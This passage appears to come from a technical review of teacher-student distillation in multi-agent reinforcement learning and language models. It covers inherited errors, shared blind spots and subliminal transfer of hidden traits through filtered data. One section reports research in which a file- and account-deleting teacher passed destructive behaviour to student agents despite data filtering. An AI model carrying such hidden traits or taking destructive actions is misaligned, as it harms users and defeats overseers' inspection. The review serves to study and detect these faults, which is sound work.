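| Plain copying with messages | 79 | 70 | 83 | 71 |

Students can benefit considerably from a message channel that the teacher never used. Adding messages to plain copying raised success from 62% to 79% with four robots and from 48% to 83% with eight. This is a fairer test than the drop from 97% to 31%, which exaggerates the channel's value because the system without messages did only half as well as plain copying.

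These messages were free, but if they had a cost, a copying loss would not include it. In the two-door game, signalling is worthwhile only if a signal costs less than 1. At a cost of 1.2, a pair that signals when the prize is on the right earns 0.9, less than the 1.0 it would earn by always going left. The copying loss still favours signalling, because the pair that signals matches the teacher's choice of door every time.

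The same fault affects skills for gathering information. The teacher in TigerDoor never listens, and LEAP's crop teacher never zooms in. Students of a non-zooming teacher lost much of their habit of zooming in, so copying can also remove a skill that students already had.

### Recoveries missing from the data

A teacher may be able to recover from mistakes that never appear in its students' training data. To prepare CoDiMAD's training data, Tao and colleagues ran the finished teacher without randomness and discarded every episode that failed or contained a collision. The students therefore had no examples of what the teacher does after a robot hits a wall or a teammate.

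This filter may remove a lot of data. In box pushing, the teacher averages 1.18 collision detections per episode. If these occurred independently, only about 31% of episodes would contain none. The real share is probably higher, because a robot stuck against a wall can trigger many detections in a row. Discarding failures also shifts the data towards easy starting positions.

The filter makes sense because without it the students would also copy the movements that led to collisions. A more selective filter could cut out the moments before a collision and keep the recovery. But Tao and colleagues did not train any students on unfiltered data, so the harm from their filter has been argued but not tested. CoDiMAD's students collide about twice as often as their teacher in box pushing but at about the same rate in pursuit, so the collision figures don't settle whether the filter does harm.

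*Distilling Policy Distillation* provides more direct evidence from single-agent experiments, which compare ways of collecting training data on small random tasks. When the student acted during training instead of the teacher, it matched the teacher much better in rare situations and reached the teacher's full performance in about a third as many steps. Letting the teacher act gave better results only on agreement with the teacher in the teacher's own runs. Engineers who test students only on held-out recordings of the teacher are using that measure, so they could choose the students that are worst at recovering.

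Letting the students act helps only if the teacher has good answers for the situations they reach. Cho and colleagues' teacher for a team of ships lacked such answers, and left supply ships idle while other ships ran out of fuel. Similarly, *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) lists studies of language models in which the teacher's guidance became less reliable as the student's text moved away from what the teacher would write. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) proposes judging a teacher by whether it pushes the student in the direction that would raise the student's expected reward, rather than by how well the teacher itself performs.

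### Errors that students copy faithfully

If a warehouse simulator lets robots brake instantly, a teacher trained there may drive at full speed until it is right next to a shelf. Students that copy it perfectly will do the same and crash in the real warehouse. An error in the reward has similar effects. If the reward includes no penalty for blocking an aisle, the teacher is not trained to keep aisles clear, and neither are its students.

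Training the students on reward as well as on the teacher's answers doesn't help here, because the same simulator supplies the reward. ADVISOR would also miss the error, as it misses any mistake the teacher makes consistently. RAIL removes the teacher's private information, but the student then runs the teacher's own policy, so any other fault carries over unchanged. Tao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their own simulator and reality, and say that real robots would need controllers and tests that account for how they actually move.

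The most direct test of inherited errors comes from language models. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a known error in teacher models and measured how much of it reached the students. The task was to list scores for eight items. The teachers were trained to end the list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, an error the students initially almost never made. The students then wrote their own lists, and their teacher scored every token. The table shows how many percentage points the students' error rates rose within 42 training steps.

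| Student | Teacher's error rate (%) | Rise with teacher first in the KL divergence | Rise with student first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.4 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8 | 23.4 | 0 |

Both losses are smallest when the student matches the teacher, errors included, so the difference lies in how quickly they get there. Let $p$ be the student's probability of making the error and $q$ the teacher's. In a simplified model, training changes the student's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, at these rates:

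$$\text{teacher first: } 2\eta\,(q - p) \qquad\qquad \text{student first: } 2\eta\, p(1-p)\left(\log\tfrac{q}{1-q} - \log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The second rate contains the factor $p$, so a student that almost never makes the error learns it very slowly. With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, the rates are about $0.4\eta$ and $0.008\eta$. The model predicts the actual speeds poorly, but an intervention supports the basic idea. When the researchers gave the student-first loss the larger step at the point where the error occurs, and left the direction of the step unchanged, the students learned the error.

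Putting the student first delays such errors but does not reliably prevent them. With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen3 runs came to make the error about as often as the teacher. Qwen3 students that started out making the error in just 0.11% of outputs picked it up within the original 42 steps. A student can also pick up an error along with a useful correction. One student often continued past the end of the list, and training on the faulty teacher fixed this but made the student stop early in 9% of outputs. A teacher without the planted error fixed the problem just as well and caused almost no early stopping.

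These results suggest that in teams, a teacher-first method such as TAD-PPO would pass on rare errors faster than a student-first method such as MAGPO. The same mechanism might also slow the learning of rare but useful actions, such as rescuing a stranded ship. Xin Li and colleagues tested only errors, so this question remains open.

Training a teacher for one task can also cause errors in unrelated tasks. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model for one task changes its outputs on others. Students that learn from this model then forget some of what they could do before.

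### When students do better than their teacher

Students don't always inherit their teacher's limits. Rusu and colleagues trained one network on three Atari games, using a separate teacher for each game. The student averaged 116.9% of its teachers' scores when trained with KL divergence, and 105.1% when it learned only their best actions. A network of similar size that learned all three games from reward reached 83.5%. The student's gain over its teachers came mainly from Q*bert, because the teachers for the other two games were already close to perfect.

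Copying can remove errors that the teacher makes only occasionally. If a teacher picks a wrong action 20% of the time and a student copies its probabilities exactly, the student can avoid the error by always taking its most probable action. But if the wrong action is the teacher's most probable one in a situation, a student following this rule will always take it there. Students trained partly on reward can also outperform the teacher, as TGRL's student did in the lava maze. Even then, a better average score doesn't show which of the teacher's faults remain, since a student can improve in common situations and still fail in the same rare ones as its teacher.

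### One teacher for the whole team

When all the students learn from one teacher, they may all fail in the same situation. Suppose three robots search a building, and each overlooks an object in 5% of situations. If their failures are independent, all three overlook it in one situation out of 8,000. If they always fail in the same situations, all three overlook it in one out of 20. When every robot has to succeed, shared failures do less harm, spoiling 5% of attempts, compared with about 14% for independent failures. Shared blind spots therefore do the most harm in teams that rely on agents to make up for each other's failures.

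Students are more likely to take over the teacher's blind spots when all the agents share one student network. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) warns that such agents behave identically, which can be a disadvantage when a task needs complex coordination. *MD-BED* (2026) proves that the best team of identical policies cannot beat the best team whose members may differ, because teams of identical policies are a subset of all possible teams. Shared networks can still be the better choice in practice because every agent's experience trains the same parameters. Both papers suggest giving the network each agent's number as an input, so that agents can take different roles. But if the teacher makes the same mistake in every role, the students can still learn it.

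Averaging several separately trained students of one teacher can cancel the mistakes that differ between them, but not a mistake that all of them learned from the teacher. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such ensembles in single-agent tasks. Splitting up a shared policy partly remedies a different problem, the loss of cooperation caused by exploration during reward-based training. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separate groups kept cooperating under more exploration than a single shared policy allowed, but cooperation still collapsed when exploration was high.

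Using a different teacher for each agent would make shared blind spots less likely, but the agents might then follow incompatible conventions. In the two-door game with signals, a pair also earns 1.45 if they agree that a signal means left and silence means right. But if agent 1 signals when the prize is on the right and agent 2 reads a signal as left, agent 2 goes to the wrong door every time. The pair then earns $-0.05$ on average, less than two agents that never communicate. Students of one teacher learn compatible conventions but may have the same problem with an agent from another team.

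When Koirala and Campbell made two of eight robots uncooperative, the students' success rate fell from 92% to 79%, while the teacher's fell only from 98% to 95%. If the added difficulty affected both equally, it would explain only about 3 points of the students' 13-point drop. This is limited evidence about how students handle unfamiliar partners, because the uncooperative robots ignored everyone instead of following a different convention.

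### Traits that the training data do not show

Inspecting the training data may not reveal what a teacher passes on. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published a version of their study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

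1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

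The explanation by Cloud and colleagues depends on teacher and student starting from the same model. Suppose acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output changes with the parameters. A gradient step that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

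$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher along $\Delta$ and usually moves closer, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. If the two start from different parameters, the difference between their outputs no longer reduces to $J\Delta$, and the argument fails. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory covers only a single step. The paper follows the effect over many steps in a small image classifier.

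In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the shared starting point is necessary. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students that trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control. The last column gives the median percentage-point gain in the animal's probability among those students.

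| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order of data | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different model sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

All these rates are well above chance, so the traits can pass between different models, but the effect is much stronger when the models are the same. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When the researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, students in the family of models shown in the table still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while those in a second family acquired only 5% to 36%. The data therefore contained traces of the trait, though a human reader would be unlikely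 to notice them.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only with this kind of limited training. But Tang and colleagues obtained it in a small model when they trained all the parameters, so it is not just a product of LoRA. It still depends heavily on the model and the training settings. Nief and colleagues also found that it weakened or disappeared when the test instructions differed from those used in training.

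In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested more serious behaviour in software agents. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then recorded it on harmless tasks. They removed every recording that contained a deletion command or any of a long list of related words. Students trained on the remaining recordings then faced tasks where deleting was possible but not required, such as handling a suspicious file. In the first test the students wrote a plan, and in the second they carried out their actions in a simulated system. One control group learned from a teacher trained on random tasks, and another from a teacher trained on the same examples with reversible actions in place of deletions.

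| Agent | Plans with a destructive first action (%) | Episodes that ended in destruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Student of teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5 | 33.9 |

The controls show that some of the increase in the first test comes from distillation itself. Training on short plans makes a student commit to an action sooner, whatever its teacher preferred. The rest seems to come from the deleting teacher. A second language model checked the filtered recordings for signs of deletion and removed only one of 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the effect.

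The results varied greatly between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test. The filter may also have passed on information, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the recordings and the tasks that remained could reflect the teacher's bias. Dang and colleagues could not determine what carried the trait. In nearly all cases, the students still obeyed explicit instructions not to delete.

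It is not known whether any of this happens in teams of robots or game agents. A student network that starts from its own random parameters and receives different inputs than its teacher does should be much less at risk than a student that starts as a copy of the teacher. The risk is greater for teams of language models, which often start from the same model as their teacher.

### Checks that could reveal each fault

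To find missing recoveries, engineers can start the teacher and the students in situations that the teacher never reaches on its own, for example with one robot pushed off course or facing the wrong way. Comparing the outcomes narrows down the cause:

| | Students succeed | Students fail |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher succeeds | no fault in this situation | gap in the data, or students lack information |
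| Teacher fails | students have overcome the fault | possibly an inherited fault |

A situation in which both the teacher and the students fail may be impossible to solve, so the test needs a third group, trained without the teacher. If that group succeeds, the students' failure probably comes from the teacher. The third group's networks should be the same size as the students' and receive the same information. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) compares single agents of equal size in this way. Its students matched or outperformed agents trained directly on the games, even though they scored below their larger teacher. An average over ordinary games can hide a rare fault, so the comparison also has to cover unusual starting situations.

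Counting the teacher's actions may reveal skills it never needs. If it never listens, signals or looks around, engineers can ask whether an agent with a local view would benefit from doing so. They can then train a small team on reward with that action available, starting with agents that already use it, because agents that never signal may not discover that signalling helps. Blocking the students' messages during a test shows how much the students depend on them.

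Comparing the students with a team trained without the teacher may not reveal errors in the reward or simulator, because a team trained in the same simulator can learn the same errors. To find them, engineers can change the friction or sensor noise, use a second simulator, or test on real robots. They also need to measure outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as blocked aisles.

A record of which agents failed in each situation can reveal faults shared across a team. The team's overall success rate doesn't show whether three robots overlooked the same object or different ones. Replacing one agent with a student of another teacher tests the team's conventions and may also expose a blind spot if the new agent succeeds where the others fail.

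Tests for hidden traits should include a control group whose teacher lacks the trait but was otherwise trained identically, as in the deletion experiment. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations instead of relying on data inspection. Such tests work only if engineers know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, a method of searching for transferred traits without knowing in advance what they are. It builds on the observation that almost all output from a teacher with a trait seems to carry that trait.

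Students must also choose actions during testing in the same way as they will when deployed. Xin Li and colleagues found that Qwen3 students looked almost perfect when they always produced the most probable output, but made the teacher's error at about its usual rate when their outputs were sampled. Rare errors also require many test runs, with about 3,000 needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs.
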